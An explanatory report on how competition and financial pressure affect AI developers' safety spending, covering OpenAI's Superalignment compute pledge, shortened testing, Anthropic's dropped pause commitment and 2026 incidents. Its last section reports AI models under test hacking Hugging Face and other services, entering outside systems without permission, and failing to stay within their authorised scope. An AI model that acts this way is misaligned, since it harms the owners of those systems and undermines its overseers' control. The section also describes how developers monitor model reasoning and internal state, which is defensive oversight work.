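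If competition limits what companies spend on safety, donors and governments could pay for better safety methods and give them away. But a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe suggests that part of the benefit may be lost. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains this safety-performance tradeoff (SPT) model and presents an interactive version.

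In this model, a company trades off performance against safety. A safety breakthrough lowers the risk at every level of performance. The company can keep its performance the same and enjoy the lower risk, or build a more powerful system at the old level of risk. Economists call the second response risk compensation. For example, a driver may go faster because he is wearing a seatbelt, though seatbelts usually still save lives on balance. Competition strengthens risk compensation, because a company that doesn't use the breakthrough to increase performance may lose to one that does.

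In the budget example, the entire safety benefit of a new method can disappear. If two firms have *a* = 0 and the method halves the danger, so that the winner's system fails with probability *x*/2 instead of *x*, each firm doubles its capability spending from 1/3 to 2/3 of its budget. The chance of disaster stays at 1/3, while safety's share of the budget falls from 2/3 to 1/3. A donor who funded the method would have sped up progress without reducing the risk.

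A larger breakthrough does help. If the method removes three-quarters of the danger, the firms would like to spend 4/3 of their budgets on capability. They can spend no more than their whole budgets, so the chance of disaster falls to 1/4. Modeling Cooperation describes the same pattern with a practical limit on performance in place of the budget. Once companies reach that limit, every safety improvement reduces risk. Oddly, this implies that small improvements may do the most good among companies that care least about safety, because those companies are already at the limit.

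*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, considers rival states deciding when to deploy a risky technology. In this setting, some safety improvements raise the total risk because they tempt a state to use a version it would otherwise have held back. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements always help, and that level is lower for more hostile rivals. The draft also suggests that close races are not always the most dangerous. A state that is far behind, or not very hostile, has little reason to gamble. A hostile state that is only somewhat behind may cut corners to win, in which case the danger falls if it catches up.

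It is uncertain how much of this would happen in practice. Modeling Cooperation thinks an outright increase in risk is highly unlikely, because it requires restrictive assumptions. In Gan's calculations, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. With larger improvements, the faster race also cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress even makes restraint easier to sustain. None of these papers measures the offset at a real company. A partial offset seems the best guess, since a complete one requires firms to turn every gain in safety into capability without hitting any other limit.

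### The commercial case for safety

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, but they don't generally compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure have made safety failures expensive for the companies that cause them. The same forces could work on AI developers. Customers who can recognise an unsafe product will pay less for it or buy another. A company that causes harm may lose its reputation, face lawsuits, or bring strict regulation on itself. Being first also may not be worth much. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and if those advantages are large, developers have less reason to hurry.

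Suppose customers in the budget example value reliability, so that a dollar of safety work adds a quarter as much to a firm's competitive strength as a dollar of capability work. With *a* = 0, the safety share rises from 0.67 to 0.89 for two firms, and from 0.56 to 0.74 for five. If a dollar of safety work adds a third as much, two firms put their whole budgets into safety. That last result should not be taken literally, but it shows that the race argument weakens quickly when customers value safety work.

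Competition can raise safety spending, as it does among the firms that buy access to the model in the supply chain Tsoy describes. His example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers wrong advice about cancelling a booking. An agency whose chatbot makes such mistakes loses reputation or faces penalties. Safety training therefore lowers the agency's costs, which helps it take business from the others.

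A company's financial incentive to spend on safety depends on it noticing its failures and paying for them. Askell and colleagues give several reasons to expect this incentive to be weaker in AI than in other industries. Developers and their customers may be unable to judge how safe a complex model is, and many of the harms fall on third parties. A disaster could also cost more than the company owns, and liability gives it no reason to prevent damage beyond what it could pay. If AI improves very quickly, customers and courts may react too late to make a difference.

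### Which safety work is at risk

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different kinds of safety work.

The commercial case for preventing failures is strongest when they are frequent, visible and easy to trace. A business will notice if its customer service chatbot invents refund policies or insults people, and it can switch to another supplier. Even without rivals, developers have good reason to pay for reliability, basic refusals and the protection of customer data and model weights, and competition may well increase spending on all of these.

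The race argument applies to safety work that delays a release or uses scarce compute, and whose benefits customers can't see. Examples include lengthy tests for dangerous abilities before launch, research into whether a model would behave differently when unobserved, and holding back a finished model until its safeguards improve. A company that skips such work may see no ill effects for years, and its rivals gain nothing from pointing out the omission if buyers can't check. The argument applies only partly to safeguards against rare but severe misuse, such as help with biological weapons. Few customers would pay extra for these safeguards, but a single publicised case of misuse could lead regulators to act against the developer.

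Even a company with no rivals would underfund safety work that customers can't see, because most of the benefits go to people other than the company and its customers. But it would have more time to do the work and would lose less from a delay.

If both arguments are right, stronger competition would lead developers to spend more on reliability and less on slow work that customers never see. Their total safety spending could then rise while the work most relevant to catastrophic risks shrank, and a developer that published only the total would appear to be doing better.

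## Does a tight budget cut safety first?

A shortage of money can shrink a safety budget even without competition. A company with no competitors may cut safety because its revenue has fallen, while a company with billions in the bank may cut it to release a model before a rival does. More money would help the first company but might not help the second.

Safety is cut first only if it loses a larger percentage of its budget than other teams do. If a company's budget falls by 20% and every team loses 20%, safety has less money but the same share of the total.

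### Why safety is easy to cut

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) gives two reasons why managers short of cash might choose to cut safety spending. This spending pays a firm back slowly, through less downtime, fewer lawsuits and lower wages, since workers want extra pay for dangerous jobs. Serious accidents are also rare, which makes it hard to show investors what the money bought. A firm that needs cash this year may therefore turn down a safety project that would more than repay its cost over ten years. One of the paper's examples is the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

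Both reasons seem to apply more strongly to AI. Revenue and scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, appear soon after a release. But if a safety team prevents a disaster, the result looks the same as if there had never been any danger.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows how this difference in visibility affects people's effort. It models a job with several parts, where the employer cannot watch the worker directly and pays according to measured results. The opening example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure.

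Suppose an AI engineer spends effort *t*₁ on capability and *t*₂ on safety, and earns a bonus of α₁ or α₂ for each unit. The personal cost of effort, *C*, depends only on the total. The engineer then maximises

α₁*t*₁ + α₂*t*₂ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂).

If the bonus rate for capability work (α₁) is higher than the rate for safety work (α₂), the engineer can earn more without working any harder by moving hours from safety to capability, and so puts all their effort into capability. If nobody can measure safety, α₂ is zero, and any bonus for capability has this effect. The employer may do better to pay a fixed salary with no bonuses, as long as the engineer will still do a reasonable amount of work.

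More often, an employer can measure safety, but badly. A bonus then depends partly on luck, and a worker who dislikes risk wants compensation for that. In the model, if the errors in the two measurements are unrelated, the compensation is ½*r*(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂²), where *r* is the worker's dislike of risk and σ₁² and σ₂² are the amounts of noise in the two measurements. For a simple case, assume that the employer needs equal amounts of both kinds of work, that each unit of effort is then worth *p*, and that effort costs the worker half the square of the total. Both bonuses have to be equal, and the best rate is

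α = *p* / (1 + *r*(σ₁² + σ₂²)).

If *r* and σ₁² are both 1, raising the noise in the safety measurement from 1 to 8 lowers the best bonus from *p*/3 to *p*/10. The bonus for capability falls too, even though capability is no harder to measure. A developer that keeps strong rewards for capability while measuring safety badly should therefore expect its staff to neglect safety. Outside testing might improve the measurement, but studies of auditors give some reason to doubt assessors paid by the companies they assess.

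Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting the job, so that one person does the easily measured tasks for strong rewards and another does the rest for weaker ones. A separate safety team on fixed salaries follows this advice. This keeps the team from being drawn away from safety by better-rewarded tasks, but it can still lose money and compute, because executives divide these between teams and investors judge the executives by results they can see.

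A company doesn't have to be poor for this to happen. Some evidence comes from listed companies, whose managers have a very visible target in analysts' earnings forecasts. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) notes that eBay's share price fell 22% when the company missed a quarterly forecast by one cent. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found higher injury rates at US firms that met or just beat forecasts than at firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. Magelssen (2017) puts the difference at roughly 12%. The higher rates coincided with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending. Lack of money alone doesn't explain this pattern well, because the firms that missed their forecasts had lower injury rates than those that just met them.

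### Injuries when money is short

Cohn and Wardlaw tested whether scarcity itself affects workplace injuries. They matched government injury records for 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of 2,251 US firms, excluding banks and regulated utilities. Their main estimate compares each of about 7,900 workplaces with itself in different years. When a firm's debt rose by 22 percentage points of its assets (one standard deviation), its injury rate was 5.6% higher the following year, and its rate of injuries that kept someone off work was 6.5% higher. Injury rates were related to past debt but not to future debt, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the borrowing.

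The results for cash were weaker. Firms with more cash had fewer injuries, but the link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. They therefore studied three events that changed some firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety, and compared the affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones.

| Event | Affected workplaces | Estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow | Main weakness |
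|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Those of firms with foreign profits | More cash, 8.7% fewer injuries | The actual windfall was just over a quarter of this size |
| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Those of firms with a lot of debt due in 2008 | Less cash, 11.9% more injuries | Injury trends already differed before the crisis |
| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | Non-oil workplaces of oil producers | More cash, 8.4% fewer injuries | Only 150 workplaces in 19 firms |

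The percentages look large partly because Cohn and Wardlaw scaled them up. The tax holiday itself reduced injuries by only about 2.4%. When they matched workplaces strictly within industries, the estimate was the same size but statistically significant under only one of two methods. Each event is weak evidence alone, but any alternative explanation would have to account for the same pattern in three unrelated settings.

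It is still unclear whether firms cut safety before other spending. Cohn and Wardlaw measured injuries because companies generally don't track what they spend on safety, and other research finds that firms short of cash cut investment of all kinds. A workplace could therefore become more dangerous even if the firm spent the same share of a smaller budget on safety.

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied accidents at 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the next year, equivalent to a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures. The estimate is imprecise because airline accidents are rare. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own record, which counts against the idea that good management explains both profits and safety.

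The link between profits and accidents came mainly from the smaller airlines in the sample. The largest airlines showed no clear link, and in the 1980s they reported more hazardous incidents when they were more profitable. Airlines have some discretion over which incidents to report, so the accident figures are more trustworthy than the incident figures.

Later research on airlines found a more complicated pattern. *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, from BYU News, describes Madsen's analysis of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. A 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal in either direction was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Scarcity alone can't explain this, because it would have made the airlines doing much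 worse the most dangerous. Like the earnings study, this suggests that managers are most tempted to skimp when they are close to a target.

Some research finds that more debt goes with better safety. Cohn and Wardlaw mention a 2003 study by Filer and Golbe in which firms with more debt had fewer safety violations, though its sample was small and a firm can become more dangerous without breaking a rule. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) provides stronger evidence from workplaces of 244 listed US companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007, usually with a lot of borrowed money. Injuries per employee fell by 11% to 15% compared with similar workplaces elsewhere, and the improvement lasted at least four years.

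Injuries fell less after the more heavily indebted buyouts, which fits the earlier finding that debt is harmful. But other changes outweighed the effect of the debt. Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners had collected more information and monitored operations more closely. Injuries also fell further at companies that many stock analysts had followed. Cohn and colleagues speculate that this was because the buyout freed managers from quarterly forecasts. By contrast, *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds more injuries after a firm breaks its loan conditions and creditors intervene.

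### Injuries when business is good

A shortage of money is only one reason to neglect safety. When a company's product becomes more valuable, each hour spent on safety training or maintenance costs more in lost sales. Economists call this the opportunity cost of safety, and it rises during a boom, even though the company has more money to spend.

*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separated the two effects using data on US metal mines from 1983 to 2015. World markets set the prices of the 16 metals and ores in the study, so no single mine could influence them. When the price of a mine's own metal rose by 1%, its injury rate rose by 0.15% in the next quarter. Routine government inspections found 0.13% more safety violations, and 0.05% more of the violations that inspectors blamed on serious negligence by the operator. Longer hours alone don't explain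 the increase in injuries, because the rate is per full-time worker. New recruits alone don't explain it either, since injuries also rose among miners with more than six months at the mine.

Some mines belonged to companies that also mined other metals. If a company owns a gold mine and a silver mine, a higher silver price gives it more money to spend at the gold mine without making an hour of gold mining more valuable. Extra cash of this kind made mines safer. A 1% rise in the prices of the sister mines' metals lowered a mine's injury rate by 0.021%.

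The two percentages are not comparable, although the second is only a seventh of the first. A mine receives only part of its sister mines' windfall, and the 0.15% is net of the benefit from the mine's own extra cash. The comparison does show that a windfall can leave workers less safe, which a theory based only on scarcity would not predict.

### What carries over to AI

A frontier developer in 2026 is more like a mine in a boom than a factory in debt, because it can have plenty of cash and still be short of compute. Former safety staff at OpenAI have complained about this shortage. Suppose a unit of compute earns $1 million when it serves customers, and a safety experiment that needs one unit saves the developer an expected $2 million in future losses. The developer runs the experiment. If demand then raises the earnings from that unit to $3 million, the developer has more money than before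 but a financial reason to cancel the experiment. It could avoid the choice by buying more compute, but getting chips and data centres takes time.

AI developers that can raise billions resemble Rose's large airlines more than her small ones. Whether that is reassuring depends on why the large airlines had steadier safety records, and Rose offers two possible explanations. Large airlines may have easier access to money or better-informed customers and investors, which might also protect safety work at a rich AI company. Alternatively, the federal aviation regulator may watch large airlines more closely, but this would not protect safety work at AI companies, which face nothing like an airline's inspections.

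Airlines and factories also pay for many of the injuries they cause. Passengers can choose another airline, insurers can raise premiums, and workers can demand higher wages. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that an extra injury costs a firm about $99,000, although they warn readers to treat the figure with caution. If it is roughly right, firms short of cash neglected safety even when injuries were expensive. AI developers may pay much less for harm to outsiders, so studies of employees and passengers could understate the problem for AI.

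The studies make it plausible that money and output pressure affect safety at AI companies, but they are a poor guide to the size of the effect, and no figure comparable to 5.6% exists for those companies. Catastrophic AI failures, unlike workplace injuries, happen too rarely to count. Replacing a worn valve is also quite different from doing months of research that may find nothing.

### More money, smaller share

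New funding may not reach safety work, and even when some of it does, capability work may get a larger part. Suppose a developer has a budget of 100 and spends 10 on safety and 90 on capability. Investors then quadruple the budget to 400. The developer doubles safety spending to 20 and puts the other 380 into capability, so safety's share of the budget falls from 10% to 5%. Safety received 10 of the 300 in new money, or 3.3%.

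The developer could truthfully announce that it had doubled its safety budget, and a critic could truthfully reply that it had halved safety's share. Whether the amount or the share matters more depends on the work. A general method for detecting deception in models might cost 15 to develop, however many models the company builds. The amount matters more in this case because only the new safety budget is large enough to fund the method.

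The cost of testing, however, may grow with the number and ability of the models. If adequate testing costs 8% of capability spending, the developer needed 7.2 at first and could afford it. It now needs 30.4, and its whole safety budget covers only two-thirds of that. Keeping safety at 10% of the larger budget would have provided 40, enough for the testing but not for the new method as well.

Safety's share of the budget can also be misleading in a downturn. If the total budget fell from 100 to 50 and safety spending fell from 10 to 8, safety's share would rise from 10% to 16% even though its staff had less money.

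Cohn and Wardlaw write that a high level of workplace safety may be a luxury for a firm short of resources. In economics, a luxury is something that takes a growing share of a budget as the budget grows. If AI safety were a luxury, its share would shrink in bad years and grow in good ones. The mining evidence gives a reason to doubt that it would grow in good years, because much of the AI industry's new money comes from customers who want more output and investors who expect stronger models, which makes capability work more attractive. A grant that a developer can spend only on safety is closer to the sister mine's windfall, although managers can still offset part of it by moving the developer's own money out of safety.

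## Have AI companies delivered the safety resources they promised?

A developer can try to protect safety work from these pressures by promising it resources in advance. OpenAI made the best-known such promise on 5 July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team had four years to find a way to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Sutskever and Leike wrote that the company was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem.

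The plan depended on compute. The team wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a huge scale. It also intended to deliberately train misaligned models to check that its methods would catch them. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike's tweet that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

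### What the 20% could mean

OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, an amount that does not grow as the company buys more chips. Leike's tweet left out the words "secured to date", which set this limit.

The timing was also unclear. A source cited in Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, said nobody ever told the team how to calculate its share. The share could have been 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

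A hypothetical example shows how much these readings differ. Suppose the compute secured by July 2023 provides 100 units a year, and OpenAI's total compute then doubles annually, which is slower than its recent growth. The first row of the table shows what many people took the promise to mean, and the other three use the readings Kahn's source described.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute over four years |
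|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of each year's compute | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 amount each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| Mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 1.3% |

The largest total is 15 times the smallest. OpenAI could also keep the promise more easily by waiting, since the 17 units in the last row would be only 2.1% of its compute in the fourth year.

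### What the team received

The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, and OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work all told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set its compute budget every quarter, and researchers who needed more between budgets could ask for "flex" compute, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and the sources said that others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one,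 but one source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

Five of the sources said the team's access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a board member, voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If access got worse after the vote, much of the problem may have come from a falling-out specific to OpenAI, but if the team was always short, it looks more like the ordinary competition for chips inside any frontier developer.

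In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported the size of the shortfall in *The New Yorker*, in a passage that the commentator thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it received between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Researchers believed OpenAI kept its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained, Murati reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

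The accounts of four people in a position to know what the team could use are good evidence that it got far less than a fifth. The exact range is less certain because OpenAI has not published records that would confirm it. Some of the four may have been among Kahn's anonymous sources, in which case the two articles partly repeat the same evidence. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes internal memos that Farrow and Marantz drew on, but the quoted passage credits the compute figure to the four people, not to a document, and doesn't specify whether they were counting chips or calculations. If the team had 2% of the chips and those chips were half as fast as the average, it could do only about 1% of the calculations.

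A fifth of the compute may have been more than 25 people could use. Farrow and Marantz valued it at potentially more than $1 billion, which would be at least $10 million per person per year over four years. The refused requests show that the team wanted more compute than it got, but they don't show that it could have used the full fifth well.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. That summer, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, five US senators asked OpenAI what steps it was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if it was not doing so, what percentage it did dedicate.

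Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July 2024 that the company would uphold its promise to allocate 20% over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He said the promise had always covered safety efforts across the company, not one team, but gave no figure for what OpenAI had delivered so far. Altman wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

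The original announcement partly supports this reply. In it, Leike and Sutskever called their team the company's "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute. But they were writing about contributions to superintelligence alignment, and they described OpenAI's work on misuse, bias and the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as additional to the new effort. If OpenAI counts all of that work towards the 20%, the target becomes much easier to reach.

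OpenAI may well meet the promise in this broad form. Suppose a fifth of the 2023 compute was worth $1 billion. OpenAI's total compute budgets for 2025 and 2026 come to about $67 billion, based on Epoch AI's figures. It would need only 1.5% of that to meet the promise, and safety testing, safeguards and monitoring across the company could plausibly use that much. The four years also run until July 2027, so nobody can yet show that OpenAI has broken the promise as written.

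The evidence is much stronger that OpenAI didn't keep the promise as its own researchers understood it. They had planned their work around the promised compute, most of which they never received. OpenAI still benefited from the promise, which Leike told Farrow and Marantz was "a pretty effective retention tool".

### Less time for testing

Testers need time with a finished model before its release, but competition gives developers a reason to shorten that time. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut testing time, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The report cited eight people familiar with the matter, who said that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate models, and that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources.

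GPT-4, released in 2023, went through six months of testing. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had days to evaluate o3, a newer and more powerful model. Sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. This is some direct evidence for the race argument, though the sources are anonymous and they describe testing time rather than budgets. In City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, one current tester said this was when the company "should be more cautious, not less".

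OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who then led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. That could be true, because six months of calendar time may include a lot of waiting. But if the same number of testers worked throughout both periods, each would have to work 26 times as fast to fit six months of work into a week. Software can send a model thousands of dangerous questions overnight, but it helps less when a test needs outside experts to judge the answers, or a set of questions that nobody has written yet.

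One complaint is easier to check because it concerns published documents. OpenAI had committed to test for misuse by giving its models extra training on subjects such as biology, to find out how much a determined criminal could get from them. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. In its safety report for o3-mini, OpenAI described a biological task that the older GPT-4o could solve after such training, but gave no results for newer models. OpenAI replied that no standard requires this kind of test, and that it follows best practice and documents its methods openly.

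The sources also objected that OpenAI sometimes tested "checkpoints", which are versions of a model saved before training has finished. OpenAI says these are nearly identical to the models it releases. If so, testing them saves time with little downside, since testers can start before training ends. However, a late change could introduce a fault that the testers could not have found.

OpenAI has since announced changes in the other direction. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was increasing its safety testing because it expected its next models to make biological weapons easier to develop. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a pause after the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. More testing could have made up for some of the earlier cuts, but outsiders cannot tell unless the company publishes how long testers spend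 on each model.

### When a safety team disappears

After closing its Superalignment team, OpenAI disbanded another safety-related team, mission alignment, in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Despite its name, the team promoted the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, so its closure is weak evidence of a cut in technical safety research.

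The Preparedness team had a more central job: assessing whether new models could cause severe or catastrophic harm. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team in July and moved senior employees to other teams, where they would handle dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying the company had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) treats the disbanding as disputed.

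Both sides may be describing the same reorganisation. When a company splits a central team into specialist groups, the work can continue even though the team no longer exists. Neither side gives staff numbers from before and after. Heidecke had also recently left the company, according to the *Financial Times*, and so had Joshua Achiam, who had led the mission alignment team. Departures like these can weaken safety work even if the company fills every post. Kahn's sources said that without Sutskever, Superalignment had nobody with enough influence to win arguments over compute.

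Moving safety staff into other teams doesn't necessarily reduce the resources for safety, because they may have more say over a product if they work beside the people building it. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". But Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis suggests that staff who share a team's deadlines and bonuses have reason to put the visible work first. If 20 safety researchers join product teams and come to spend half their time on product work, the company loses the equivalent of ten full-time safety researchers without dismissing anyone.

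### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Most of this evidence concerns OpenAI, partly because it promised a specific amount and partly because many of its staff talked to reporters. This does not show that OpenAI treats safety worse than its rivals do. A company that makes no specific promise cannot be shown to have broken one, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not published the share of compute they give to safety.

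The evidence is most discouraging for xAI. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found no sign of a meaningful safety team at the company. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, testified during his lawsuit against OpenAI that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk", and agreed that xAI had this risk too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. He was speaking about the profit motive in general, so his testimony does not show how many people or chips xAI assigns to safety.

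In Finke's count, the safety share of Google DeepMind's publications rose slightly, which is a faint sign of improvement. Neither that share nor the D+ that the Future of Life Institute gave Meta shows whether either company has increased its safety budget.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a different kind of promise, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the protections the company intends to have in place as its models become more capable. The policy no longer includes this commitment. A pause would have given Anthropic's safety staff more time but delayed new models.

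Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reason was that a developer loses ground if it pauses while an equally strong rival continues.

There is a reasonable case for the change. If only one developer pauses, the most capable models may soon come from a less careful company, and the delay does little good. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint lasts because each firm expects the other to respond to its actions. If a firm promises to pause whatever its rivals do, the promise gives them no reason to slow down too.

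The objection is that the new condition removes the promise when it is most needed. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader is under the most pressure to cut safety when a rival is close, which is also when Anthropic no longer commits to stop. The promise is also harder to check than before, because an outsider would have to know how far ahead Anthropic is, and that depends partly on models its rivals haven't released.

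None of this shows that Anthropic spends less on safety than it did before February. The company built the new version around Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports, which may give outsiders more to examine. It also changed its promise publicly, whereas OpenAI left its 20% pledge in place and reinterpreted what it covered. Anthropic's approach was more honest, but each company could decide what its own promise meant or whether to keep it.

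### What makes a pledge checkable

For an outsider to check a promise of resources, it needs five things:

- a denominator, which is the total that the percentage refers to
- a period, with amounts due at set dates
- a definition of safety that settles which work counts
- a named recipient, who can say whether the resources arrived
- an outside check, by someone who can see the records and is free to publish the result

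The table scores OpenAI's 2023 pledge on each, with 1 for a clear answer, ½ for a partial one and 0 for none.

| Requirement | What OpenAI provided | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | Compute "secured to date", but no published amount or unit | ½ |
| Period | Four years, with no schedule within them | ½ |
| Definition of safety | Superintelligence alignment, later widened to safety efforts across the company | ½ |
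| Named recipient | Superalignment as the main team, with an unspecified part for others | ½ |
| Outside check | None | 0 |

The total is 2 out of 5, and the most serious failing is the zero for access to records. An auditor with that access could have reported the team's share under each reading of the promise, and readers could have judged for themselves. The public would have had to rely on leaks without it, even if the promise had been perfectly worded. The senators' questions came closest to an outside check, but the senators had only OpenAI's reply as evidence.

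A better pledge might have promised the Superalignment team at least 5% of OpenAI's research compute in every quarter until July 2027. It would have measured compute in hours of chip time, adjusted for chip speed, so that the company couldn't meet the target with its oldest hardware. It would also have listed the projects that counted, so that the company couldn't relabel product work such as instruction-following as safety to reach its target. Any law requiring a minimum share would need the same details.

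A fixed share of compute can be wasteful if the team has too few people to use it. The pledge could let the team release compute it doesn't need, provided that the team itself decides to and the auditor records the decision. Anyone reading the accounts could then tell unused compute from refused requests. The company could also keep its total compute secret, since the auditor would only have to publish the percentage.

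## What did incidents and investors do to company safety spending in 2026?

Companies sometimes move resources to safety without having promised to. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test hacked Hugging Face and, according to Forlini, four other services. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic found that four of its models had also entered outside systems without permission during security tests.

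Both companies then accepted delays, extra computing costs and staff transfers while Anthropic was selling shares to the public and OpenAI was preparing to do so.

### OpenAI's pauses

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and search them for weaknesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold while smaller runs continued. Forlini writes that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

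OpenAI's new safeguards may have stemmed partly from an earlier commitment. The company told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Its Preparedness Framework, which is its policy on severe risks, committed it to pause development if a model reached a "critical" level of danger. On 7 August, tests of an unreleased model called Astra gave such strong results that OpenAI could not rule out that level for cyberattacks. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework and could change the condition for a pause.

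OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing Astra six days later. In late September, the Associated Press reported a second pause, which covered training and other tool-using work with OpenAI's most capable models. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving the release probably cost OpenAI more than the two-week pause, because it had presumably already paid for most of the model's training and now had no sales from it.

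OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that investigating the Hugging Face hack probably used between $4 million and $15 million of compute. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is about $50 billion, so it spends $15 million in less than three hours. The lost time almost certainly cost far more than the investigation, but outsiders can't estimate how much.

### What a 20% overhead amounts to

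OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Software now reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and other programs monitor the model's internal state. Anything suspicious goes to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. Staff must stop the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

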